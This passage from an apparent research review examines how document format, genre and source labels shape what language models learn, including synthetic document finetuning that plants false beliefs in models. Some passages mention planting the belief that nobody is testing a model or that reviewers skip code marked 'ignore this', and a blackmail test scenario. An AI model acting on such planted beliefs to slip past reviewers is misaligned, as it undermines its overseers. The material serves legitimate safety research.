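Some of the influence came from form. For the 7B model, the influence scores of all 5 million documents on a question about the chemical symbol for gold and one about the housefly's larva had a correlation of 0.63, the highest for any pair of factual queries. The facts are unrelated, but both are short "what" questions whose answers put the key word in quotation marks. Ruis and colleagues also concluded that superficial similarities could explain most of the correlation between the equation queries, though not the stronger correlation between the slope queries.

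The sample contained 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, so it may have missed rare documents with a large influence. Missing them matters less for counting genres than for finding a particular document, because a random sample includes common genres in roughly the right proportions.

#### Early and late in training

Both studies calculated influence on models that had finished pretraining. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tracked influence throughout training in 18 runs of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They defined influence as how far a text moved the model towards its final parameters, so they needed no query. They sampled 100 texts from each of 26 subject areas at each stage to stop common subjects from dominating.

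Early in training, text about literature moved models towards their final state more than text about science and computing did, but later the order reversed. These areas are topics, so the result doesn't establish a difference between genres, but a genre's rank could change during training in the same way. The early results are less reliable. In the smallest model, the correlation between Nishida and colleagues' approximation and exact values was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late.

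### Documents that state a fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues tested whether documents that state a fact have the most influence on a model's ability to recall it. They used 5,415 facts, with queries such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". They trained the finished 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on a single text and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

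| How the researchers chose the texts | Average change in probability |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact | +0.52% |
| BM25, a search method based on matching words | +0.41% |
| TrackStar | +0.90% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but the sentences it found changed the model's predictions less. In a search of all 365 million training passages, the passages TrackStar retrieved raised the probability by 2.11%, compared with 0.83% for BM25's.

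Many of the passages that TrackStar ranks highest support an answer only indirectly. For a query about an Ethiopian man named Alemayehu who died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. The model may be predicting the city from the name. Facts that the model learned early in training may also have small gradients by the end, which would make the documents that taught them look unimportant. The gap between stating a fact and influencing its prediction was smaller, but still present, in larger and better-trained models.

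Researchers therefore can't measure a genre's influence by how often it states facts. They also can't infer from a high multiplier that a genre often states facts, since the multiplier could be high because the genre is full of common names.

#### Long texts, short texts and single words

A genre of long documents, such as novels or specifications, could look influential only because of its length. When Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues did not scale gradients to the same magnitude, they often retrieved long, irrelevant passages, because long passages tend to have large gradients. Scaling removed much of the problem, although long or repetitive passages still turned up at times. One consisted mostly of one repeated notice about which languages a page was available in.

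Scaling also has a drawback, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) observed in a controlled test of influence functions in *Under the Influence*. They trained pairs of small GPT-2-style models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection without sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a pair of names connected by a fact (Paris and France, for example). They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the other got wrong, so the removed sentences had to matter. Then they counted how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential had the property.

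| Property | Best share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" and similar sentences | 86% |
| Word order in questions | 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| Agreement of "himself", "herself" and so on | 30% |
| Facts, in openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

On average, the highly ranked sentences were relevant, and many that lacked the property still gave indirect support. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

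About 22% of the top sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," had no finite verb. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Because that example reads like a news dateline, someone counting genres in such rankings might conclude that news is a good way to teach a model about capital cities, when the sentence ranks high only because it is short and names a city.

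These models were each trained only once, on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. The basic problem probably does apply to them. A high score is evidence that something in a document helped with the answer, but finding out what takes another experiment.

### Advocacy edits on Wikipedia

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines the influence of encyclopedia text. Volunteers called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians had added sourced material on animal welfare to 115 Wikipedia pages, many about restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on 118 of these additions together with 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles. They then used MAGIC to estimate each document's influence on 80 queries about animal welfare and 90 general queries about the same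 companies and people.

They repeated this with five random seeds, each with a different document order. For the animal-welfare queries, the ten most influential documents were all advocacy edits in every run. For the general queries, four to six of the top ten were edits, as expected by chance.

A second test used TrackStar on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 36 of the edited sections and 36 other sections from the same articles. The edited sections made up 68% of the top five results for animal-welfare queries and 52% for general queries.

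They also fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the edits and another on the random passages, to check whether training on the edits changed the model's predictions. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Model | Animal-welfare text | Other Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on other passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

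Each copy got better at the kind of text it had trained on. The abstract describes the animal-welfare text as held out, but the researchers tested both copies on the training texts, according to the methods section. Part of the improvement may come from memorizing those exact passages. Brazilek and colleagues didn't measure what a chatbot would tell a user about animal welfare, or whether it would treat animals' interests as more important.

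The edits and the comparison passages all came from Wikipedia, so their shared encyclopedic style can't explain why one group outranked the other. The groups differed in topic, and the edits ranked high only when the queries were about their topic. A news report or a forum post about a supermarket's cage-free eggs might have ranked just as high. The researchers acknowledge that they had no animal-welfare text by other writers to compare with.

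The edits that ranked near the top in most runs gave specific commitments, organisations and dates, while scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position did not rank there consistently. Specific writing may have raised the top edits' rank, or those edits may have contained more of the information requested in the queries.

Brazilek and colleagues, who work with animal-welfare research organisations, argue that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in the largest commercial models. Their estimate compares the sizes of pretraining datasets, but they measured the effect by fine-tuning a model on 236 documents, half of which were advocacy edits. In a pretraining run of trillions of tokens, the 118 short edits would be a tiny share of the data, even if developers repeated Wikipedia several times.

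### A test with matched content

None of these researchers compared the influence of the same content in different genres. A researcher could probably do so with an existing model, because Grosse and colleagues' word-order experiment scored sentences that had never been in the training data. The researcher could write each of several hundred invented facts as an encyclopedia entry, a how-to guide, a specification, a story and a chat, and score every version.

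Each version would need a twin with the same form and a different fact. Otherwise a chat could score well only because it resembles a query in chat form. The effect of format on learning the fact would be

(chat with fact − chat without fact) − (entry with fact − entry without fact)

In an invented example, the chat scores 0.30 with the right fact and 0.22 with a different one, while the encyclopedia entry scores 0.20 and 0.05. The chat has the higher score, but the fact accounts for only 0.08 of it, compared with 0.15 for the entry. The format effect is the difference, −0.07, which favours the entry.

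The versions should have similar lengths and mention the key names equally often. Where a format allows it, the researcher should also write versions with the answer before and after the cue, to separate word order from genre. The queries should include questions, unfinished sentences and lines in a story. For a study of values, they would also include choices between actions. Scores from several stages of training would show whether the ranking of formats is stable.

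The scores would still be estimates, so the last step is to train on each version and see whether the predicted differences appear. Training for a single step, as Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues did, is the check that takes the least compute. Training small models from scratch with several seeds would be a better check, and the compute it needs is manageable. Sindlinger and colleagues used about 1,730 GPU-hours for their entire project, including failed runs.

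## Learning facts from documents, plain statements and chats

Researchers can compare formats without the problem of added knowledge by teaching a model a false claim, since almost all the support for the claim is then in the new training text. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) describes a way to do this. A language model writes thousands of documents in which the claim is true, and the model being taught trains on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. Safety researchers use the method to study situations they can't easily stage, such as a model that believes nobody is testing it.

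Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how firmly models believe such claims and which kinds of training text best produce that belief. One claim they tested was that cakes should be baked at 450°F (about 230°C); the usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C).

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The method has six steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which professional bakers use 450°F. It includes reasons for the practice and some of its consequences, so that the documents agree on the details.
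2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
3. Turn each type into specific ideas. A textbook could become a chapter on oven settings for trainee pastry chefs.
4. Generate documents from each idea, at about 500 tokens each.
5. Have the model criticise and revise each document.
6. Train on the results with next-token prediction.

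Slocum and colleagues mostly trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been trained for chat. They used 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Generating the documents with a small Claude model cost about $80 per claim.

In some tests, they asked the model about the claim directly. In others, they gave it a task where the claim would matter, such as writing code for a smart oven, suggesting safety rules for a bakery kitchen or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one.

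The models accepted most of the 24 false claims, used them in these tasks and defended them in debates. A reasoning model trained on the cake documents noted in its chain of thought that 350°F is common advice, but still chose 450°F. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were harder to teach. Wang and colleagues trained a model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but recognised the true one when it had to choose between descriptions of the two.

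### Consistency, directness and variety

To find out what makes a document effective, Slocum and colleagues started with a poor collection in which some documents contradicted the description, some were vague about the claim, and some contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude revised the collection several times, with a different goal each time. Belief rose substantially when the revisions made the documents more consistent with the description or more direct about the claim. Making the documents more realistic, or making the people and institutions in them seem more credible, had much less effect.

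A correction by Wang and colleagues also suggests that consistency matters. They first reported that revising the documents drastically increased belief. Two months later they found that a bug had kept the model that wrote the first drafts from receiving the description, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. Once they fixed the bug, revision brought only a modest gain. Revision therefore seems to help a lot when it fixes contradictions, but little when the documents already agree. In the later study, a second round of revision left belief unchanged or slightly lower.

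Directly repeating a claim can strongly influence a model even when the text rejects the claim. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models came to believe claims that their training documents flagged as false.

The variety of the documents had a different effect. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. A single prompt produced paraphrases of the description. Using more prompts barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in related tasks. A model trained on paraphrases might therefore give 450°F when asked for a baking temperature, yet fail to allow for the extra heat when planning a bakery kitchen. The experiments on invented metals and other single facts, described at the start of this reference, showed a similar gap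 between reciting a repeated statement and using it.

This may also explain a result that seems to favour plain statements. Wang and colleagues compared training on reworded descriptions with training on revised documents, using a million tokens of each. Both worked about equally well on the strictest test, in which the model is given the true and false descriptions and picks the more likely one. That test covers only the claim itself, so it might miss the wider benefits of variety.

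Slocum and colleagues also tried plain expository text, which explained the claim without imitating a particular kind of document. Documents produced stronger belief for the same number of tokens. A plausible reason is that a textbook, a news story and a recipe column mention the temperature in different contexts. Headlines and bylines are an unlikely explanation, given how little realism mattered in the other experiment. A fairer test of document format would generate the expository text from as many distinct ideas as the documents.

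A model also learned about equally well from real and synthetic documents. Wang and colleagues collected real reports of events that happened after the model's training data ended, and trained it on the same number of tokens of real or synthetic text.

### How much text it takes

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Less plausible claims needed more documents.

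Repeating a smaller collection often worked too. With the number of training steps fixed, using far fewer unique documents did not weaken the model's belief in the more plausible claims, but it worked less well for the least plausible ones. One of these was that human reviewers always ignore code that follows an "ignore this" comment. When the model saw 2,000 documents about twenty times each instead of 40,000 once, the share of its answers consistent with this claim fell from 80% to 50%.

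A million tokens is a tiny fraction of a pretraining run of several trillion, but it is a lot of text about one claim. In these experiments, the models were also trained on it in a short burst after all their other training. A writer therefore can't use the threshold to estimate how many web pages it would take to change what a future model believes.

How readily a model adopts a claim also depends on how likely it rated the claim beforehand. Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before it was trained on the claims. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between claims on most tests. A comparison of formats could therefore give different results for a claim the model already rates as likely, because almost any text would be enough to teach it.

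### Chats, and which words count

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with synthetic chats between a user and an assistant. In one chat, the user wants reading for a baking course, and the assistant recommends 450°F as an established professional standard. How well these chats worked depended on a setting called loss masking.

In chat training, developers usually leave the user's words out of the loss, because they want the model to learn to write replies. The formula becomes

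loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that is masked. The model still reads the masked tokens and uses them to predict what follows, but it gets no direct training in predicting them.

Masking the user's words from the loss can reduce how much a model learns from a fact that the user mentions first. Suppose a user asks whether 450°F is right for a sponge cake, and the assistant says it is and repeats the number. If the model can copy "450" from the question, it might give the number a probability of 0.9 in the reply, for a loss of about 0.1. If the question had not mentioned a temperature, the probability might be 0.02 and the loss about 3.9, which would leave much more to learn. (These probabilities are invented.) Including the user's words in the loss would also train the model on the first "450", where it has nothing to copy.

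The chats produced weaker belief than documents did when Slocum and colleagues computed the loss only on the assistant's words, but they worked as well as documents when the loss also included the user's words.

They didn't establish why. Copying can't explain every case, since the user in their published example never mentions a temperature. The amount of text trained on doesn't fully explain it either, because that user's message is only about a fifth as long as the reply. Training on both sides of the conversation may lead the model to treat it as a text about the world instead of as a lesson in how the assistant talks.

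Training on documents differs from ordinary chat training in both the layout of the text and which words count toward the training loss. In this experiment, documents lost their advantage once all the words counted, which is evidence against the idea that document format is better in itself.

Masked chats can also work very well. Slocum and colleagues used chats to teach false claims to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models because the company's finetuning service couldn't train on plain documents. The largest of these models showed some of the strongest belief in the study. The user's words were presumably masked, since Wang and colleagues report that the service trains only on the assistant's words. However, the study had no document-trained GPT-4.1 for comparison, and a more capable model may learn more from either format.

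#### Masking a tag on purpose

Masking also helped in the document experiments. Training on thousands of documents about one claim can make a model bring it up in unrelated conversations. To reduce this, Slocum and colleagues put a short tag before each synthetic document and masked the tag. The model learned to bring up cakes, the subject of the documents, after the tag, and was less likely to do so without it. It still treated the claim as true when asked about it. Mixing in ordinary web pages also reduced the unrelated mentions.

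In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model on documents about thousands of facts. Before each document they put a different fact in a masked tag, whose words didn't count towards the loss. They then put a fact the model had never seen in the tag and asked simple questions about it. The original model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source in 9% of responses, compared with 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% with 10,000. The model had learned to treat the words in the tag as true, even though it was never trained to predict them. When a user challenged the fact, the model's belief was weaker than with separate training for each fact.

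### Anthropic's constitution in two formats

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared documents and chats with more closely matched content. The researchers, at Anthropic, wanted to teach a model about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. They generated documents about the constitution and converted each one into a chat. Claude invented a question that a user might reasonably ask, and a lightly reworded version of the document became the reply.

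The researchers repeated this for several sets of documents with different framings. Some described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, some how Claude tends to behave, and others what Claude prefers to do. They trained separate models on the documents and on the chats.

| What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Recall of facts about the constitution | Every document version beat the chat versions |
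| Avoiding made-up information about it | Every document version beat the chat versions |
| Answers to open-ended questions | Documents did slightly better |

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model is used to learning facts from documents because most of its pretraining was on documents. Chat training mostly teaches it how to use facts it has already learned. If a chat contains an unfamiliar claim about Claude, the model may learn either that the claim is true or that the assistant makes things up when users ask about this subject. This would explain why documents helped most on the recall and hallucination tests. Open-ended questions depend more on behaviour, which chats train more directly.

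The explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it separately, and they say they don't fully understand why documents work better. One test would be to compare chats with and without loss on the user's questions. If the model is learning a bad habit from the assistant's replies, training it on the questions too might make the chat seem more like an ordinary document and reduce the made-up answers.

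They introduce their finding with "As in Slocum et al.", apparently reading the earlier study as support for documents over chats. That study supports this conclusion when the user's words are masked from the loss, but not when every word counts. If Anthropic masked the questions, as is usual, the two studies agree, and masking could explain some of the difference between documents and chats in both. Masking would have removed few words from the loss, because the replies contained nearly all of the document text. But the user's part was also short in the published cake chat, so masking even a few words may matter.

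#### Knowing about Claude and answering as Claude

A model could memorise the constitution without changing its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues looked for signs of this in models trained on different collections of documents and then on a small amount of general chat data. Models that recalled more of the constitution also gave open-ended answers closer to it and chose blackmail less often in a fictional test scenario. However, the collections differed in size, so more training could have improved both recall and behaviour without one causing the other.

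The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think. A document can teach a model facts about a character named Claude without making the model answer fully as that character.

### Where questions and answers beat articles

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about format. They trained Google's Gemini 1.5 models on small sets of facts about people, animals, plants and companies, including many invented ones. Question-and-answer pairs were among the best formats for teaching these facts, and Wikipedia-style articles were among the worst.

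The question-and-answer pairs beat the articles both when the tests consisted of questions and when the model had to fill in a missing part of an article or finish one, so similarity to the test isn't the whole explanation. The researchers gave each format about the same amount of text per fact. The pattern held for both the larger and the smaller Gemini model.

Their articles were chat replies, though, not standalone documents. In the published example, a user asks about a shrub called *Ephedra khinganica* and the assistant replies with the article. The comparison is therefore between short and long chat replies, and it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, which compared chats with text outside a chat.

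The articles also differed from the documents about cakes. The shrub article has more than a dozen figures, including the number of valleys where the plant grows, the average length of its stems and the number of people who drink tea made from it, whereas a question-and-answer pair deals with one fact at a time. Slocum and colleagues found that direct reinforcement of a claim matters a great deal, and an article that mentions each number once in passing provides little of it. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts in every format, especially in articles.

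The studies also used very different amounts of text. Zhao and colleagues used about 10,000 characters per fact, or roughly 2,500 tokens, while Slocum and colleagues needed at least a million tokens for a typical false claim. The comparison is loose, because the cake claim contradicts what the model already knows and comes with a set of supporting details. Still, questions and answers may be the better choice for a small dataset, and varied documents may work as well when there is enough text to present the same fact in many different ways.

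In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 real Wikipedia articles about weather and sports in 2024, showing it each article 40 times. The model then answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. One question asked for the heat index in a Philippine town on a particular day, a detail that a long article on a heat wave might mention only once. Repeating the article gives the model more practice with that sentence but doesn't teach it another way to recall the fact.

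Question-and-answer training worked poorly when the model had to use a fact as one step in a longer line of reasoning. Training on examples of such reasoning worked best, although accuracy remained fairly low. As with the cake claim, a model that could answer a direct question about a fact did not always use that fact elsewhere.

### Facts that models learn but don't use

Apollo Research reports the same problem in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*. Models often recalled a new fact when asked, then ignored it in a task where it should have changed their behaviour. Apollo uses synthetic documents to test how models act, so it changed the recipe to make them recall facts more readily. It dropped the masked tag and, in some experiments, the ordinary web pages, both of which Slocum and colleagues had added to stop models from mentioning a fact too often.

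Making the documents closer to the task also helped. If a test asks a model to reorganise a TypeScript program, a general document about European regulators preferring cautious programming may have no effect. A document about what European rules require when reorganising TypeScript programs is more likely to work. Likewise, for a model that will design bakery kitchens, an article on ventilation for 450°F ovens might be more useful than another cake recipe.

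The most effective change was putting the test's own prompts before the training documents. But some models then answered users in the style of web documents and became much worse assistants, so Apollo largely stopped doing it. The change also makes a test less informative, because a model that uses a fact after a familiar prompt may not use it anywhere else.

Apollo got good results with about 9,600 documents totalling 20.5 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues used a similar number of tokens, but Apollo's documents were around four times as long. With the total amount of training fixed, several of Apollo's experiments worked best when the model saw a smaller set of documents three times, so some repetition appears to have been worth the loss of variety in those tests.

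Variety is also easy to lose by accident. Apollo found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in its synthetic data. It fixed the problem by giving the writing model a list of names and phrases to avoid and adding random names to the prompts. Apollo recommends reading roughly five documents and correcting the description before generating thousands.

Training a finished chat model on documents can damage it. After such training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b ended 2% to 10% of its responses with random tokens or text resembling web pages, while Kimi K2.5 almost never did. Apollo suspected that documents without chat formatting had caused the model to unlearn how to end a reply, but adding end markers to the documents didn't solve the problem.

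Sutradhar and Roger found that small models trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, even though their scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed. The model trained on thousands of tagged facts kept most of this ability. A format can therefore teach a claim very well and still damage the model in ways that a test of that claim would not detect.

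## Source labels and signs of reliability

Readers use a text's form to judge how much to believe it. Most would trust an encyclopedia entry about boiling water over an anonymous forum post, even if both contained the same sentence. A language model might likewise learn more from text that looks reliable. The effect of one exposure, e in the four-route product, would then depend partly on where a document seems to come from.

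### Teaching a model which source to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with labels that meant nothing to the model beforehand. They used an open model with 2.8 billion parameters and simple facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random alias, such as "xyz", and wrote definitions that link an alias to a person. Every definition included one of two tags, each a random string of six characters. The experiment had three steps:

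1. Train the model on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always fit the answers. If one links xyz to Cleopatra, the answers describe xyz as a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never fit. One links abc to Socrates, but the answers have abc living in the UK.
2. Train the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions.
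3. Ask questions about the new aliases and count the answers that fit the definitions.

The model's answers matched the new definition more often when it had the reliable tag. The second step did not reward this difference, because it contained no questions and the model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The model had apparently learned in the first step how much to use text with each tag.

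Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as small but significant, based on 20 runs with different random seeds. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. But on those questions, definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen worked better than those with the reliable tag. They can't explain this. Perhaps the model had mostly learned to discount the unreliable tag, though the reliable tag did work better when they combined the two training stages.

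They also varied how often each tag was right. A tag that was right half the time had no effect, and the gap between the two tags grew as they became more informative. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model absorbed the reliable tag's few false definitions more strongly than the unreliable tag's few true ones. A model could therefore readily learn the errors of a mostly accurate source.

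The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. It generally appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. Word order similarly mattered in the influence estimates of Grosse and colleagues.

### How a tag could change learning

The proposed explanation concerns gradients. Suppose that the model takes a small training step of size η on a definition. The loss on a related question then changes by about

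change in question loss ≈ −η (g_d · g_q)

where g_d and g_q are the gradients for the definition and the question. The product is larger when the two gradients point in similar directions. With a step size of 0.01, a product of 3 lowers the loss on the question by 0.03, while a product of 1 lowers it by only 0.01. (These numbers are invented.) The same amount of practice on a definition can therefore have different effects on later answers.

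Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage aligns the gradients for reliable definitions with those for their questions. Training on small batches tends to favour parameters at which different batches have similar gradients. Aligning the gradients for an unreliable definition with those for answers that contradict it would raise the training loss more, so training is less likely to produce that alignment.

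To check, they measured the angle between the gradients for new definitions and the gradients for questions about them, before training on either. The gradients were more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. Larger batches should weaken the alignment, and they did weaken the effect, but they also made the model worse at the whole task. The cause of the alignment is still unclear.

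Another possibility is that the model stores the two kinds of definition separately and looks up only the reliable ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify a definition's tag from the model's internal activity while the model answered a question. The classifier failed even though the tag had affected learning, which is evidence against the simplest version of this hypothesis.

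### Newspapers against novels

Writing styles are closer to document formats than random tags are. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested them by giving a model conflicting facts. They invented 1,000 people and wrote ten short biographies of each, five in one style and five in another. The second five gave a different birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. After training Llama 2 7B on these biographies, they counted how often it gave a higher probability to the facts from the first style. A score of 50% means no preference.

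| First style | Second style | Preference for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |

The model preferred formal styles, and it also learned faster from them when there was no conflict. Its preference for newspapers over novels was 64.8% even when the test sentences sounded like a novel, so resemblance to the test doesn't explain it. The preference was strongest for birth dates (80.1%) with plain test sentences, but for university subjects (83.5%) with novel-style ones. The average of about 64% is therefore more informative than the result for any one kind of fact.

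Li, Cao and colleagues propose that models favour styles that have tended to agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they added neutrally worded biographies that supported one version of the facts about some of the people, then measured which style the model favoured for people without these extra biographies. When the extra biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine out of ten supported the novels, the model preferred novels.

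The same method worked with invented newspapers. The model learned to favour the group of newspapers that most of the other biographies agreed with. It could also learn to distinguish issues of a single paper by whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

This is the closest link between the random tags and real genres, but it comes from fine-tuning on artificial biographies. It therefore can't establish that the original preference for newspapers arose this way during pretraining.

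### Famous names in synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their documents about false claims, such as the one about baking cakes at 450°F. They had Claude make four revised versions of the collection. One replaced invented people and institutions with famous, credible ones, another used believable invented ones, and a third removed all names and affiliations. These three changes did not affect how strongly the model believed the claims.

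The remaining version replaced technical terms with everyday language, which somewhat lowered belief on some tests. The drop was largest when the model had to choose between detailed descriptions of the true and false worlds. Those descriptions are highly technical, so the everyday documents may have been worse preparation for that test. The rewriting also made many documents more generic.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when a prompt contains conflicting information from different sources, models clearly favour the more credible source. The preferences they state when asked directly often differ from this behaviour. Using reputation to choose between two passages in a prompt is also a different process from updating parameters on one document at a time during training.

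One hypothesis that would reconcile these results is that a sign of reliability affects learning only if, earlier in training, it predicted whether a text would agree with other texts. The random tags predicted this perfectly. Formal style may predict it moderately well on the web. The name of a famous university might predict very little, because it appears in advertising, satire and hoaxes as well as research reports.

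A simpler explanation for why famous names showed no effect is that the documents about a false claim all supported it, whereas the tests of tags and styles included both reliable and unreliable texts. When thousands of documents already agreed, a credible name may have added little, at least for the more plausible claims.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could train a model on reports from two invented institutes, one usually right and the other usually wrong about facts that also appear in other documents. They could then train it on new claims from each institute, using few enough documents that the model's belief in the claims is still weak. If the hypothesis is right, the model should learn more from the accurate institute. If famous names still make no difference under the same conditions, the number of documents doesn't explain why they had no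 effect before.

In all these experiments, "reliable" means consistent with the other training data, which may itself be wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a widely repeated conspiracy theory could make the sources that support it seem reliable to a model.

### Training with visible labels

Developers can also add a source label to every document. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name before each text, so a Wikipedia article began with "URL: en.wikipedia.org". They excluded the label from the loss. For the last 10% of training, they left the labels out so that the model would learn to work without them.

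A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after training on 160 billion tokens with source labels, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. Each result comes from a single run.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) attached full web addresses to 90% of the text throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, their model matched one that had trained on 100 billion tokens without the addresses. By the end of training, it led by 1.1 points (47.8% against 46.7%). These gains held only when five worked examples came before each test question. Without examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%.

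They also tried to replicate the method of Gao and colleagues and found no improvement over ordinary training. Differences in the data, models and testing software could explain this result. It is therefore plausible that web addresses help, but the benefit depends on the set-up.

Labels for quality, topic and format did not help at first. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi tried FineWeb-Edu quality scores, which developers normally use to select pages, and the 24 topics and 24 formats of Wettig and colleagues. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues made both kinds of label more detailed in *Beyond URLs* (2025). The rounded quality scores had only three values because the dataset excludes pages scoring below 3, so they used scores with an extra digit. They also had a language model write free-form descriptions of each page's topic and format.

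| Label before each document | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Rounded quality score | 46.6% |
| Detailed quality score | 47.3% |
| One of 24 topics and one of 24 formats | 46.7% |
| Free description of topic and format | 47.3% |
| Five new tokens with no meaning | 47.1% |

Training with the detailed quality score also matched 100 billion tokens of ordinary training after 60 billion. Adding the web address brought no further gain. The results for each setting that beat ordinary training are averages of three runs, but differences of a few tenths of a point are still small.

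A model can probably recognise a tutorial from its opening lines, which may be why a label that gives only the format adds so little. A more detailed description can give information about the text that follows. The free descriptions covered both topic and format, so the experiment doesn't show how much the format part contributed.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model that was also trained with labels. Its pretraining documents began with their content type (such as code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source. The developers initially trained the model to predict these labels along with the text. They later removed the labels from the loss, assuming that the model had by then learned to use them.

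### Faster learning and greater trust

It is tempting to conclude that labelled models learn faster because they know which sources to believe. Testing this would require training on the same claim under two different labels, then asking about it with no label:

trust effect = log p(claim | question) after label A − log p(claim | question) after label B

If label A is Wikipedia and label B is an anonymous forum, a positive trust effect means the model learned the claim better from text labelled as Wikipedia. The pretraining studies instead compared labelled text with unlabelled text and measured average benchmark scores. Labels could help a model learn faster from both sources equally, in which case the trust effect would be zero.

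A label can also lower the loss by revealing words in the document. If a page's address ends in "water-boils-at-90-degrees", the model can copy "90" from it when predicting the text, so it learns less about how altitude affects boiling. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues think copying explains why web addresses make training loss fall visibly faster. The other helpful labels raised benchmark scores without having this effect on the loss.

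Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string and got the same average score, 56.7%. The score evidently didn't depend on Wikipedia's reputation or even its name. But this doesn't rule out the model learning during training which strings mark reliable text, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used random strings as tags.

Two other results are harder to explain by trust. The five meaningless tokens were the same before every document, so they couldn't identify reliable sources, yet they raised the average score by 0.4 points. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues also put labels at the end of documents and trained the model to predict them. Free-form descriptions of topic and format again gave 47.3%, although the model had already predicted the whole document before it reached the label.

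Gao and colleagues offer two preliminary hypotheses. Labels may help a model prioritise useful sources, which would be close to trust, or organise what it learns by source and topic.

Labels in a prompt can also change a trained model's answers. The model that Gao and colleagues trained scored 54.7% on CommonsenseQA with no label, 60.9% with the address of a trivia website before each question, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. Its parameters were the same in all three cases, so the label affected how the model used its knowledge. This might help developers who want accurate answers, but it is not evidence that the model learned less from 4chan.

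### Labels that mark a text as fiction

A novelist can describe a world in which cakes bake at 450°F without claiming that they do in reality. Developers could label the novel "fiction", but the label may not stop a model from learning the temperature as a fact. Mayne and colleagues found that models can come to believe claims that their documents flag as false.

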